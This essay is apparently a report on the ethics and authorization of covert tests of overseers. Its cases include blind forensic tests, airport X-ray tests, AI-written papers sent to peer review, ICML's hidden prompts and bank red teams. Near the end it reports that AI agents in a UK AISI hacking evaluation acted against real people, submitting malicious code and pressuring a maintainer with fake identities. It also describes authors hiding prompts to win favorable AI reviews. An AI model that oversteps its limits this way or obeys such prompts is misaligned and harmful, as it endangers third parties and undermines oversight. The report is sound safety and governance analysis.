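Critics of IRBs have a good case that the boards miss harm to institutions and third parties. The Common Rule directs boards' attention to human subjects, so they largely overlooked the websites in the Princeton study and the users of Linux. Boards also tend to lack technical expertise. Even a board that wanted to protect a company's customers might not know whether a fake security hole was harmless, and would have to rely on the researcher's word.

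Others object that more review would block useful work. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite earlier findings that boards can be slow and expensive, though they caution that this may not be true of all boards. When USENIX Security introduced its mandatory ethics section, the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Some of those papers may have had no ethical problem. Two people in the 2026 interviews noted that few submissions had raised serious concerns and warned against punishing everyone for the misconduct of a few.

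Boards could also wrongly protect institutions from criticism. A board that had to count every harm to a company might forbid a study because the company would be embarrassed to learn that its safeguards fail. The Common Rule guards against a similar problem by excluding the long-range effects of applying new knowledge, such as effects on public policy, from the research risks that boards consider.

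A board can protect third parties without protecting a company's reputation. It could count harm caused by the test itself, such as wasted staff time or a planted flaw that reaches customers, and ignore the embarrassment of an accurate result. In the Princeton study, this would have meant counting the legal fees small websites might have to pay, but not the bad publicity for websites that ignored privacy law.

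Weak review doesn't reliably protect useful research either. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper, the Zurich researchers decided not to publish, and the Princeton team deleted its data. In each case, the deception burdened people, and other researchers lost most of the intended benefit. Waiting briefly to get better advice might have saved some of the results. The Zurich team had about seven months between presenting its plan and starting the experiment, which was enough time to approach the moderators.

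Early review therefore makes most sense for the small number of studies that deceive people or plant something in a live system, but it is less clear who would provide it. Three of the junior researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted to consult conference ethics committees before starting a study, but at least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the capacity. An earlier advice service had closed, partly because few people used it.

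A voluntary service would also miss the researchers who need it most. One interviewee said that the papers with the worst ethical problems come from authors "that don't realize that ethics is applicable". Universities could reach these researchers by asking two questions that do not mention human subjects: will anyone believe something false because of this study, and could anything the researchers plant reach people outside the study? If the answer to either is yes, the plan would go to someone who understands the system under test. AI companies could ask their own testers the same questions, but the Common Rule will seldom require them to.

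## Whose consent is needed, and can it be given without spoiling the test?

A tester usually needs the pipeline owner's permission for the test and the overseers' advance agreement that such tests may happen. Neither has to spoil the result. The engineer in the opening case can agree to occasional tests without learning when they will come or which change is fake.

The main models of consent differ in how much she knows before the fake change arrives.

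| Model | What the engineer knows beforehand | What it protects | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual informed consent | The purpose and risks of this particular test | Her right to refuse this test | She may check more carefully than usual, and people who volunteer may differ from people who don't |
| Standing consent with blind insertion (placing fakes among real work) | That fake changes will sometimes appear | Her right to refuse such tests in general | Little, if the fakes are rare and realistic |
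| Notice with a right to opt out | That a fake change may appear during a certain period | Her right to refuse, provided she reads the notice | Some extra suspicion during that period, and no data on people who opt out |
| Gatekeeper consent alone | Nothing | The company's authority over its pipeline | None |
| Debriefing with a right to withdraw data | Nothing until the test is over | Her control over how the researcher uses her results | None during the test, but withdrawals can distort the results |

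A tester can combine these models. Debriefing, for example, can follow any of the others.

### Asking each person about each test

NeurIPS chose individual consent for a 2026 experiment on how reviewers work with AI. Under its published plan, reviewers would assess some papers unaided and others with an AI model. Only reviewers who agreed would take part, and they would receive only papers whose authors had also agreed. This protected the authors, who were not the subjects of the study but had the most to lose from a bad review.

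Full consent did little to spoil this experiment because the reviewers had to know about the AI model to use it, but it would interfere much more with a test of everyday vigilance. The Linux kernel's opt-in rule, which requires full disclosure to each developer, may therefore prevent some tests that the same developers would have accepted with a vaguer disclosure.

### Fake evidence in a Houston crime laboratory

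The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, has tested its analysts with fake cases since 2015. A quality division, separate from the sections that do casework, prepares items such as blood with a known alcohol concentration. It invents the details of a case and sends the items through the police property room like any other evidence. When the center expanded the program, it announced publicly that analysts in five sections did not know whether they were working on a real case or a test (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016).

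Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the division had submitted 973 fake cases by the end of 2018. Analysts had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knew they were taking part in an exercise to check a colleague's conclusions. Analysts recognized 51 of the other 861 (about 6%) as tests.

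The laboratory aimed for fake cases to equal about 5% of each section's completed work. In 2018 this meant 30 cases a month for the drug section but only one for firearms. The fakes had to be convincing, because analysts noticed when the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer. One examiner correctly suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

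*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article on the program, reports that the laboratory's managers told the analysts about the tests before they began, explained the goals, and promised to handle any problems as they would other quality incidents. They also ran a blind tasting of chocolate chip cookies to calm any fears. An analyst who reports a case as fake gets a $10 gift card from the director if right and owes him a dollar if wrong.

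The gift cards encourage analysts to report the tests they spot, which makes the 6% figure more trustworthy than it would be without them. But Hundl and colleagues write that the reward also made analysts "hyperaware" of the program, which must have made the tests somewhat less realistic. The law review article reports little or no resistance from the analysts, but it relies mainly on interviews with the laboratory's managers, which are weaker evidence than an anonymous survey of the analysts would be.

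Houston's approach also falls a little short of full standing consent. Employees were told about the program rather than asked, and an analyst who disliked it may have had little choice but to accept it. A software company could ask its engineers before the tests begin and let anyone decline without penalty. This would also give it the kind of advance agreement that the US exemption for mildly deceptive research requires.

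The laboratory did get permission from some of the other people it involved. Every request for testing has to come from a real police officer, so several officers agreed to let the quality division use their names. The division tells officers whenever it uses their names, partly so that they won't reveal the test by failing to recognize the case. A company that wanted a fake change to appear to come from a trusted colleague could make the same arrangement.

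Houston's results show that standing consent can coexist with a realistic test, but they are weaker evidence of accuracy. Firearms examiners had completed only 25 fully blind cases by the end of 2018, and even a perfect score on 25 cases is compatible with an error rate as high as 11%. The laboratory also counts "inconclusive" as a satisfactory answer when the evidence is poor. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that by June 2021 examiners had reported 51 blind cases without a wrong identification or elimination, but had called 40.3% of the comparisons with a definite right answer inconclusive. Many of these items were difficult on purpose, so the examiners may have been right to be cautious. Even so, the results show that they rarely give a wrong answer without showing that they usually give the right one.

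Hundl and colleagues estimate that a laboratory also needs at least two full-time employees to maintain the program. A large AI company could afford that, but a small open-source project could not.

### Fictional threats in airport luggage

Airports test their security staff in a similar way and on a much larger scale. Software called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or other weapon into the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is dangerous, and the software records the answer.

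The existence of these tests has never been a secret. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the system when US officials were about to introduce it. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, later explained on a public web page, *Covert Testing*, that officers could see an image of a fictional threat in any carry-on bag at any time. The TSA had tens of thousands of these images.

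Screeners who know this still miss some threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the fictional threats, and cites earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%. Fox News (2015) reports a much worse result from Orlando's airport, where 501 of 830 officers failed the test one June. A TSA spokesman said they did better in July.

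The system also helps screeners do their jobs. Real bombs are so rare that without fictional threats, screeners would get little practice and almost no feedback. This complicates the measurement, because a screener who regularly sees fake weapons probably searches better than one who never does. But if an airport runs the system all the time, that improvement is part of its normal security, so the results still reflect how well its screeners normally perform.

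A bigger problem is that some of the images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from their own airport. After adjusting for how they chose the images, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun in plain view on a small purse. The rate was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. The raters knew that every image was fake and could take their time, so they probably noticed more flaws than they would have at work. Still, a screener who learns to spot bad editing could score well without getting better at spotting weapons.

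A software company could copy the safest part of this design. It could use its review tool to show an engineer a fake change that exists only in the tool, then tell her it was fake once she approves or rejects it. The change would never enter the product's code, so customers would not be at risk if someone forgot to withdraw it. The company would have to make the fake look exactly like a real submission, as the Houston laboratory learned to do with its paperwork.

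### A warning and a chance to decline

A standing program makes sense for an employer but not for a researcher running a single test. In 2025, the company Sakana AI ran such a test at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It wanted to know whether its AI Scientist, a system that devises and runs experiments and writes up the results, could produce a paper that passed peer review.

Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes how the company first got agreement from ICLR's leaders and from the organizers of an ICLR workshop, a smaller meeting attached to the conference. An institutional review board at the University of British Columbia approved the study. Sakana AI and the organizers limited the test to three AI-written papers, out of 43 papers in all, to avoid overburdening the reviewers. The organizers told reviewers that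 some papers might be AI-generated but not which ones, and reviewers could opt out.

Two of the papers did not meet the standard for acceptance. The third received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. Sakana AI then withdrew it, as everyone had agreed beforehand, because researchers had not yet decided whether AI-written papers belonged in the same venues as human work. Because of the withdrawal, the organizers never gave the paper a final review, in which they could still have rejected it.

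The warning may have changed how people reviewed. A reviewer who knows that about one paper in 14 is AI-written may look for signs of AI and mistakenly mark down a clumsy paper by a human. But the warning hardly weakens Sakana AI's main result. If reviewers gave an AI-written paper good scores while suspecting a test, they would probably have done so without the warning too. The small sample is a more serious limitation. The company picked its best three papers, and such workshops accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at the main conference.

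Two other companies, Intology and Autoscience, also submitted AI-generated papers to ICLR workshops that year without asking first. One can argue in their defense that reviewers volunteer to judge whatever arrives, and that a paper's merits don't depend on who wrote it. The papers were also meant to be real research, unlike the flawed manuscripts that medical journals sent to their reviewers.

But reviewers give their time partly to help other researchers improve, and a software author gains nothing from their advice. Reviewers who weren't told could not decide whether to do unpaid work for a company's experiment. Organizers who weren't told could not limit the total number of tests, and only they can add up the requests and refuse some. If five companies had each sent three papers to Sakana AI's workshop without asking, 15 of its 55 submissions (27%) would have been tests, though each company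 could have honestly described its own share as small.

An opt-out protects people less than it seems to, because it treats silence as agreement. A reviewer who never opened the warning email has not consented to the test. A tester can reduce this problem by putting the warning where reviewers can't miss it, such as on the page where they accept assignments.

### What had ICML's reviewers agreed to?

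ICML's hidden-text check is hard to place in the table. The organizers approved it as gatekeepers without asking each reviewer, but the reviewers knew much more than the engineer in the opening case.

*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, December 2025) announced two rules for the conference. One prohibited any use of large language models (LLMs) in reviewing, while the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their writing. The announcement also mentioned plans for "automated tools that help detect LLM use".

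ICML reviewers stated which rule they preferred, and the organizers imposed the ban only on people who had chosen it or said they would accept either rule. In its published policy, ICML warned that anyone who broke their assigned rule might have their own papers rejected, and disclosed that the organizers would randomize some assignments as an experiment. On the review form, ICML asked reviewers to affirm that they had followed their rule and understood the penalty.

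The reviewers had agreed to the rule, and the organizers had told them about the penalty and that automated checks were likely. The organizers did not mention in the policy that they would hide instructions in the papers, but the method became public almost as soon as reviewing began on February 12, 2026. Two days later, ICML added a note to its instructions that it would not penalize papers for hidden prompts meant only to detect AI use, but it did not disclose there that the organizers had planted some themselves.

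The reviewers' agreement was only partly free. They had a real choice between the two rules, but many were required to review. ICML required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and according to the ICML FAQ, anyone with four or more papers generally had to review as well. Anyone who wanted their own paper reviewed without AI also had to be willing to follow the ban. That condition seems fair, since it only asks people to review others' papers the way they want their own reviewed. But an early-career researcher who needed to publish could not easily avoid the whole arrangement.

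For each paper, the organizers drew two telltale phrases at random from a list of 170,000, and a person checked every review that contained them. Agarwal and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.0001 that the method would wrongly flag any review by a reviewer under the ban. The organizers removed every flagged review and expelled the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

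The check was much better at catching individuals than at measuring how common violations were. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey after the reviewing, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using an LLM anyway. The hidden text exposed 506 people, only about 3% of ICML's 17,000 reviewers, although the ban did not cover all of them. The survey's 1,486 respondents may not be typical, but they could confess safely, and nobody had to deceive them. The survey would have been the better method if ICML had only wanted to know whether reviewers were keeping the rule, since hidden text was necessary only for finding out who had broken it.

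### Hidden text that looks like cheating

Some reviewers discovered the hidden text at NeurIPS by accident. Sören Auer sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents, which made the text visible, and he at first blamed a paper's authors for it. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told The Transmitter that she found it in all four papers she reviewed and in the organizers' version of her own.

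Auer's suspicion was reasonable, because authors do hide text in papers to get better reviews from AI models. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported in November that such prompts had appeared in published papers.

ICML's *Publication Ethics* treats a hidden prompt as scientific misconduct if the author intends it to obtain a favorable review, even if the reviewer was not supposed to use AI. Likewise, an author who offers a bribe is guilty whether or not the reviewer is allowed to accept it. The policy accepts hidden text intended only to detect AI use.

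The distinction is sound, since one kind of prompt is meant to corrupt the review and the other is meant to find out who wrote it. But it depends on the purpose of the text, which a reviewer may misjudge, and on who put it there, which the reviewer can't see. ICML reduced the danger to authors by telling reviewers to report any suspicious prompt and otherwise review the paper as normal. The NeurIPS organizers corrected reviewers who contacted them, but this could not help an author whose reviewer lowered a score without contacting them.

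The organizers could have protected authors without revealing the method by adding a sentence to the instructions, such as "never penalize a paper for hidden text; report it to us". This might make some reviewers suspect a check, but protecting authors who have done nothing wrong justifies a small loss of realism. Authors should also be told at submission that the organizers may add hidden material to their papers, since authors have an interest in what reviewers see under their names.

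Atito called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" and said that using them blames reviewers for the larger problems of peer review. Shah replied that people were "really tired" of reviewers who paste in AI-written text without any effort. Both may be right, because the prompts can catch careless reviewers but don't give overworked ones more time. Another NeurIPS track, which bans AI in reviewing altogether, takes a less intrusive approach. NeurIPS warns in that track's guidelines that organizers may investigate low-quality reviews for AI use, so suspicion falls on people whose work already looks poor.

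NeurIPS also promises in its handbook that an IRB independently reviews all experiments on the reviewing process. A check that exists only to enforce a rule might not count as an experiment, just as a company's test of its own engineers might not count as research. People deceived in such a check could then have less protection than volunteers in a study, even though they face worse consequences.

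### What can consent after the fact repair?

If nobody asked for the engineer's consent beforehand, the researcher can still tell her afterwards and let her withdraw her data. The bioethicist Samia Hurst recommended this in discussing the Reddit experiment. Doing so gives the engineer some control over what happens next and obliges the researcher to face the people they deceived. But she may feel the researcher is asking for permission only because it is too late for her to refuse.

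Withdrawal can also bias the results, because people who did badly have more reason to leave. Suppose 100 engineers each review one fake change and 30 of them miss the hole. If half of those 30 withdraw and everyone else stays, the researcher will count 15 misses among 85 people and report a miss rate of about 18% instead of 30%.

The researcher can limit this damage by reporting how many people withdrew. Readers could then work out that the true rate was between 15%, if all 15 engineers who withdrew had caught the hole, and 30%, if all of them had missed it. A promise not to record names would probably help more, since engineers have less reason to withdraw if they know nobody can identify them. But the researcher must then let them withdraw before deleting the link between their names and their results.

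A right to withdraw means little if an organization uses the test to discipline people. ICML could not have enforced its rule if reviewers had been allowed to remove their own violations from the record. The choice of consent model therefore depends partly on how the tester intends to use the results.

### Does consent to a test include consent to punishment?

Agreeing to be tested does not by itself mean agreeing to be punished for the results. An engineer might be willing to help her company measure how often fake holes get through, but refuse if a single miss could cost her a bonus. If the company asks her to consent only to the measurement and then uses the results against her, it has obtained her consent under false pretenses.

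Houston's analysts knew how their errors would be handled, because their managers had promised to treat them like any other quality problem. When a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a box requesting fingerprint work in a fake drug case, the laboratory added a third person to check for the box. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that European rules can require an airport screener with a low detection rate to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. That is a burden, but it follows poor performance over many images and is meant to improve the screener's skills.

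ICML's case for punishment is stronger in one respect. The flagged reviewers had broken a rule they had explicitly accepted, and they knew the penalty, whereas missing a security hole is usually an honest mistake. People who agree to a rule and its penalty don't need to approve every method of enforcing it, much as drivers don't have to approve the location of each speed camera. ICML also had far better evidence against individuals than most covert tests can provide. It would be unfair to punish an engineer for missing one fake hole out of three, even if she had agreed to the penalty.

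But the reviewers' agreement doesn't justify what happened to their co-authors, who had no way to watch how their colleagues wrote reviews. ICML's rules did warn authors that a reviewer's failure could get all of that reviewer's papers rejected, which gave them a reason to nominate someone reliable. Being warned of that risk, however, doesn't mean the co-authors did anything wrong.

The penalty was also uneven. Of the 506 flagged reviewers, 398 were the nominated reviewers for papers still under consideration, and together they lost 497 papers. The other 108 had broken the same rule but lost no papers this way. ICML had been more lenient in 2025, when it found that a handful of accepted papers contained prompts meant to win favorable reviews. It called this misconduct but decided that rejecting the papers a week before the conference, when authors had probably booked their travel, would be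 too severe. Banning the guilty reviewer's future submissions, except for work already in progress with others, would have been easier to defend than rejecting a whole team's paper.

There is also a practical reason to keep testing and punishment apart. Because the ICML survey was anonymous, almost a quarter of respondents under the ban were willing to admit breaking it. If organizers used such a survey to identify and punish people, few people would answer the next one honestly. Houston's analysts help improve the fake cases by explaining how they spotted them, and they would have less reason to do so if the tests threatened their jobs.

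A company that wants both to measure how often fake holes get through and to discipline engineers should run separate tests. The test that measures the rate can keep the engineers' names from their managers. The test that may lead to discipline should check a clear rule, such as a ban on approving changes without opening them. The company should announce the possible penalties before anyone agrees to take part and make sure the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion about one person.

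### Can the leaders of volunteers consent for them?

A company pays the engineer for her time, so it can reasonably have her spend an hour of it on a fake change. The leaders of an open-source project or a conference can decide what enters the code or the program, but they have no such claim on the time of their volunteers, who decide for themselves how to spend it.

The leaders' permission still matters a great deal, because they can cap the number of tests, keep a list of what is planted, and stop a fake item before it reaches the public. Sakana AI's experiment depended on the workshop organizers for all of this. Many of the developers who answered the GitHub survey after the Linux affair would also accept a test that the project's leaders had approved.

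But leaders can misjudge what their members want. ICML's organizers surveyed past reviewers before writing their policy. They sent one survey to 1,100 reviewers and another to 500, and received 150 and 74 replies. In the second survey, about 40% of respondents said that, as reviewers, they strongly preferred a ban on AI, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive rule. The organizers offered both rules because imposing either one on everyone would have overruled a large minority.

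However, the surveys asked about the use of AI, and the published results don't include a question about hidden text. The strong support Shah reported came only after the event. People who were glad to see careless reviewers caught would speak up, while those who felt insulted by the check might quietly decline to review the following year. The organizers could have asked in the same surveys whether reviewers would accept undisclosed checks, without describing them.

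Majority support would not justify testing everyone either. If 80% of a project's maintainers welcome covert tests, the project can test them and leave the others alone. A vote is needed only for decisions that must apply to everyone, such as whether fake changes may enter the project at all. The leaders can make that decision for the community, but they should let each volunteer refuse to be a subject.

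This freedom to leave has to be real. Volunteers can usually leave if they dislike how their leaders run things, but an ICML author who had to review to publish could not leave without giving up the paper. The more a community relies on compulsory work, the more its leaders resemble employers, and the less they can assume that everyone has chosen to take part.

The fairest time to ask for consent is when people join. A project could add a line to its guide for maintainers, explaining that its leaders sometimes approve tests that use fake contributions, that nobody will publish individual results, and that any maintainer can decline to take part. New maintainers would know what they were agreeing to, and the project could ask existing ones once instead of before every test. Months later, few of them would be thinking about the tests when an ordinary-looking change arrived.

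## Who can authorize a covert test, and what does the law say without authorization?

A covert test needs permission from whoever controls each thing it touches. In the opening case, the company's managers could allow a fake change in the company's own code, but not in an open-source library the product uses, because that library belongs to someone else. Two officially approved tests, in an Iowa courthouse in 2019 and at a British government institute in 2026, went wrong because they reached things the approvers did not control.

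### How European banks test staff who don't know

The European Union requires some financial firms to undergo covert tests. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, they must run a "threat-led" test at least every three years, as the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow explains. In such a test, a red team imitates the firm's most likely attackers on its live systems.

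The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) from the European Central Bank (ECB) describes how to run a covert test. The detailed DORA rules, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), follow the same method. According to an ECB guide from November 2025, only DORA and those rules are legally binding, so they prevail over the framework.

Under the framework, a small group of insiders at the bank, called the control team, knows about the test, manages its risks and can stop it. Everyone else who defends the bank, including staff at its outside suppliers, belongs to the "blue team" and doesn't learn of the test until the end. The red team usually comes from an outside firm, and the largest banks are not allowed to use their own employees. A test manager from a public authority follows the whole process and can refuse to certify the test if someone compromises its safety or secrecy.

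Before any attack, the bank lists the functions and systems in scope, and its management body should approve the list. The bank's contracts with the testers must name forbidden acts, such as destroying equipment without permission, attacking systems outside the scope, and threatening or bribing employees. The red team then writes a plan that includes the rules of engagement, permitted and forbidden techniques, ethical limits on deceiving staff, and emergency contacts. The control team and the test manager must both approve this plan and any later change to it.

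Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks. The red team logs everything it does and reports to the control team at least weekly. The control team can halt the test at any time if it fears damage to a system. Some of its members are at the top of the bank's chain for reporting security incidents, so they can step in before an employee who spots the fake attack calls the police. If the testers come across a real intruder, the control team can suspend the test. If they find a critical weakness, the bank can start repairing it before the test ends.

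Afterwards, the head of the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers remove anything they left behind and plan for copies that may remain in backups. They have four weeks to write their report, and the defenders have ten weeks to write their own, comparing what they noticed with what the testers did. The two sides then replay the attack together and try out alternatives. The test has no pass or fail result. This debriefing is far more extensive than the one the Linux maintainers got, and it lets the people who were deceived learn from the test.

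The framework is a limited model for ethics because it relies on gatekeeper consent, meaning a bank can agree to a test without asking its employees whether they accept being deceived. The bank's agreement does not settle every legal question either. The ECB expects it to "mitigate many of the legal concerns", but tells banks to get a separate legal analysis of activities such as collecting employees' passwords. It also recommends that banks write permission for testing into their contracts with technology suppliers, because a bank cannot authorize tests on a supplier's machines on its own.

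### When a statute replaces the owner's permission

Some government testers do not need permission from the organization they test. In early 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a "no-notice" test of an unnamed federal agency. Its red team imitated a foreign state's hackers over a long period (CISA, 2024). Nobody defending the network noticed for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. The red team then told the defenders and worked with them on the weaknesses it found.

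Federal law lets CISA look for weaknesses in civilian agencies' systems with or without the agencies' permission. Even so, a few trusted contacts at the agency knew about the test while it was running. The red team warned them early about an unpatched server so that the agency could fix it before a real attacker found it. CISA's power to test without permission does not cover private companies. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a similar test of a critical infrastructure organization, which had requested it.

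The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has gone further in deceiving officials. It can legally investigate how the government spends public money without the consent of the agency under audit. In 2014, its investigators applied for subsidized health insurance by phone and online as 12 invented people, and the federal insurance marketplace approved 11 of them. In 2007, the GAO reported that its investigators had used a sham company to obtain a license for radioactive materials within 28 days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had issued the license, suspended its licensing program after the GAO told it about the test.

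Like the engineer in the opening case, the officials who processed those applications had not been asked to consent. But elected legislators had given the GAO the power to test them, and the GAO answers to those legislators for how it uses that power. The same power could support a covert test of how a federal agency checks the AI systems it buys. It would not cover a private company's code review merely because many people use the company's product.

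### The arrest at the Dallas County Courthouse

In 2019, Iowa's Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. It had hired the firm for similar work in 2015. The written rules of engagement named two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, and allowed them to secretly enter three buildings, including the Dallas County Courthouse, between September 8 and 13 if they did no significant damage. The testers carried an authorization letter signed by court officials, who had specifically asked that nobody warn the local police.

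These details come from the *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the testers filed in their later lawsuit. It is one side's account, but much of it relies on police camera recordings.

Late on September 10, the testers got into the courthouse, set off the alarm on purpose and waited. Six officers arrived after midnight and read the letter. A sergeant phoned one of the officials who had signed it, and the official confirmed that the test covered the courthouse. At 12:54 a.m., a deputy told the testers they were free to go.

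Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived two minutes later. He told the testers that the building belonged to the county, not the courts, and ordered his deputies to arrest them. They spent about 20 hours in jail, accused of burglary and possessing burglar's tools, and the court raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October and dropped them on January 30, 2020, as KrebsOnSecurity reported.

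The testers sued the county and the sheriff. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), wrote in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that the county agreed in January 2026 to pay them $600,000. The two men wrote in *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the settlement confirmed their work had been authorized.

The county had argued that a state official could not let anyone into a building the county owned. The security blog Breached.company reports that the county settled a few days before jury selection without admitting liability. No jury therefore decided who could authorize the test. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that Leonard continued to insist that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could have approved such work.

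The Judicial Branch had a claim to test the building because it had offices there. But it was a tenant, so in authorizing the test it was also giving permission on behalf of the county, its landlord. It could have avoided the dispute by also getting a signature from one senior county official sworn to secrecy. This would have made the test slightly less secret, and the sheriff's response was arguably part of what the test measured.

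The emergency contact also lacked the necessary authority. The officers at the scene accepted his word, but the sheriff ordered the arrest without speaking to any state official, and none could have overruled him. The two employees who were arrested had stayed within their written instructions. A graduate student who sends a fake change on a professor's orders could end up in a similar position, probably with a weaker authorization letter.

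### The AI agent that left the exercise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Unlike CISA, it cannot compel testing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to obtain models and relies on the goodwill of the companies that make them.

In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well AI agents could hack a simulated network. As a trusted partner of the developers, it had switched off the filters that normally block such behavior. It also gave the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models.

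In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin "between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

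The maintainer faced much the same situation as the engineer in the opening case, although AISI had not set out to test anyone's code review. The code was truly malicious, and nobody had a plan for withdrawing it. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to the evaluation, but their agreement covered only their models. Neither the maintainer nor GitHub had agreed to anything, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service.

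AISI had given the agents the internet access they used, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. But AISI had not decided what they were allowed to do with that access. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, citing the institute's technical report, notes that the agents were never "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet".

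AISI identified several other causes. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the intended limits. The error was only part of the explanation, because agents also left the exercise in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough. Nobody was monitoring the agents in real time. The institute's general security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began.

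A clear instruction might not have prevented the worst of it, because a model may not stay within the limits it is given. In October, AISI (2026) attributed the incident partly to alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended, and wrote that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves. Instructions can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into outside organizations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake.

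AISI ended every run within an hour of noticing the traffic. It cut off access to the models later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's main authority on computer security. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with, and it contacted the other people affected. It published its report a week after the discovery and planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By early August it had searched about 40,000 records of past evaluations for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

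AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests until it had made three changes. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, monitors watch each test as it runs, and test designers assume that a model may try to exceed its limits. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) announced that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

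### What should an AI company's authorization cover?

An AI company that wants to test its own overseers can adapt the banks' rules, adding provisions for outside platforms and AI agents. The written authorization should settle at least the following points.

| Subject | What to settle | For the fake change in the opening case |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Which systems are targets, which are off-limits, and who controls each one | One code repository and its AI reviewer. A separate block keeps the change out of every release. |
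| Data | What the testers may read, record and keep, and when they must delete it | The reviewer's verdict and the engineer's comments, without her name. No customer data. |
| People | Whom the testers may deceive, by what means, and how the company may use the results | Engineers who have given standing consent. No threats, bribes or invented personal emergencies. |
| Outside platforms | Which outside services the test will touch, and whether their owners allow it | No false GitHub account unless GitHub agrees. No contact with outside projects. |
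| Agents' permissions | Which tools, accounts and network addresses an AI agent can use, and when its access expires | An agent may propose changes to that one repository and can reach nothing else. |
| Stopping | Who can halt the test, on what grounds, and how to reach them at any hour | The head of security or the release manager, each acting alone. |

The most useful rule is that someone who controls each item in the test must sign for it. If the test needs a supplier's server, the supplier signs. If the company can't find anyone entitled to sign for an item, it should remove that item from the test. This rule would have exposed the problem in Iowa before the testers arrived, and AISI would have had to ask who could agree on behalf of people its agents might meet online.

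Companies will often change their method because of the row on outside platforms. If the fake change appears only in the company's own review tool, or comes from a colleague who knows about the test, the company doesn't need GitHub's permission to use a false identity.

Limits on agents have to be technical as well as written. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, advises leaders who approve hacking tests of AI not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. Someone should also check the boundary from outside before the test starts, since the Claude models' instructions described a boundary that did not exist. Agents also need a clean environment for each run. In AISI's exercise, some agents found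 and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left online.

The control team needs to see the same alerts as the overseers so that it can stop the test in time if something goes wrong. A safety analyst who believes a fake log may warn customers or report an incident to a regulator, so someone on the control team must be in a position to intercept that decision. The team should also rehearse an emergency stop, as the Australian guidance recommends.

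A company that tests itself also lacks the outside test manager that the banks have. It could appoint one, such as an auditor who holds the list of planted items and can end the test without asking its designer. This matters most when the company hopes for a flattering result, because otherwise the same managers would choose the test, run it and report the score.

### Computer-misuse law in the United States

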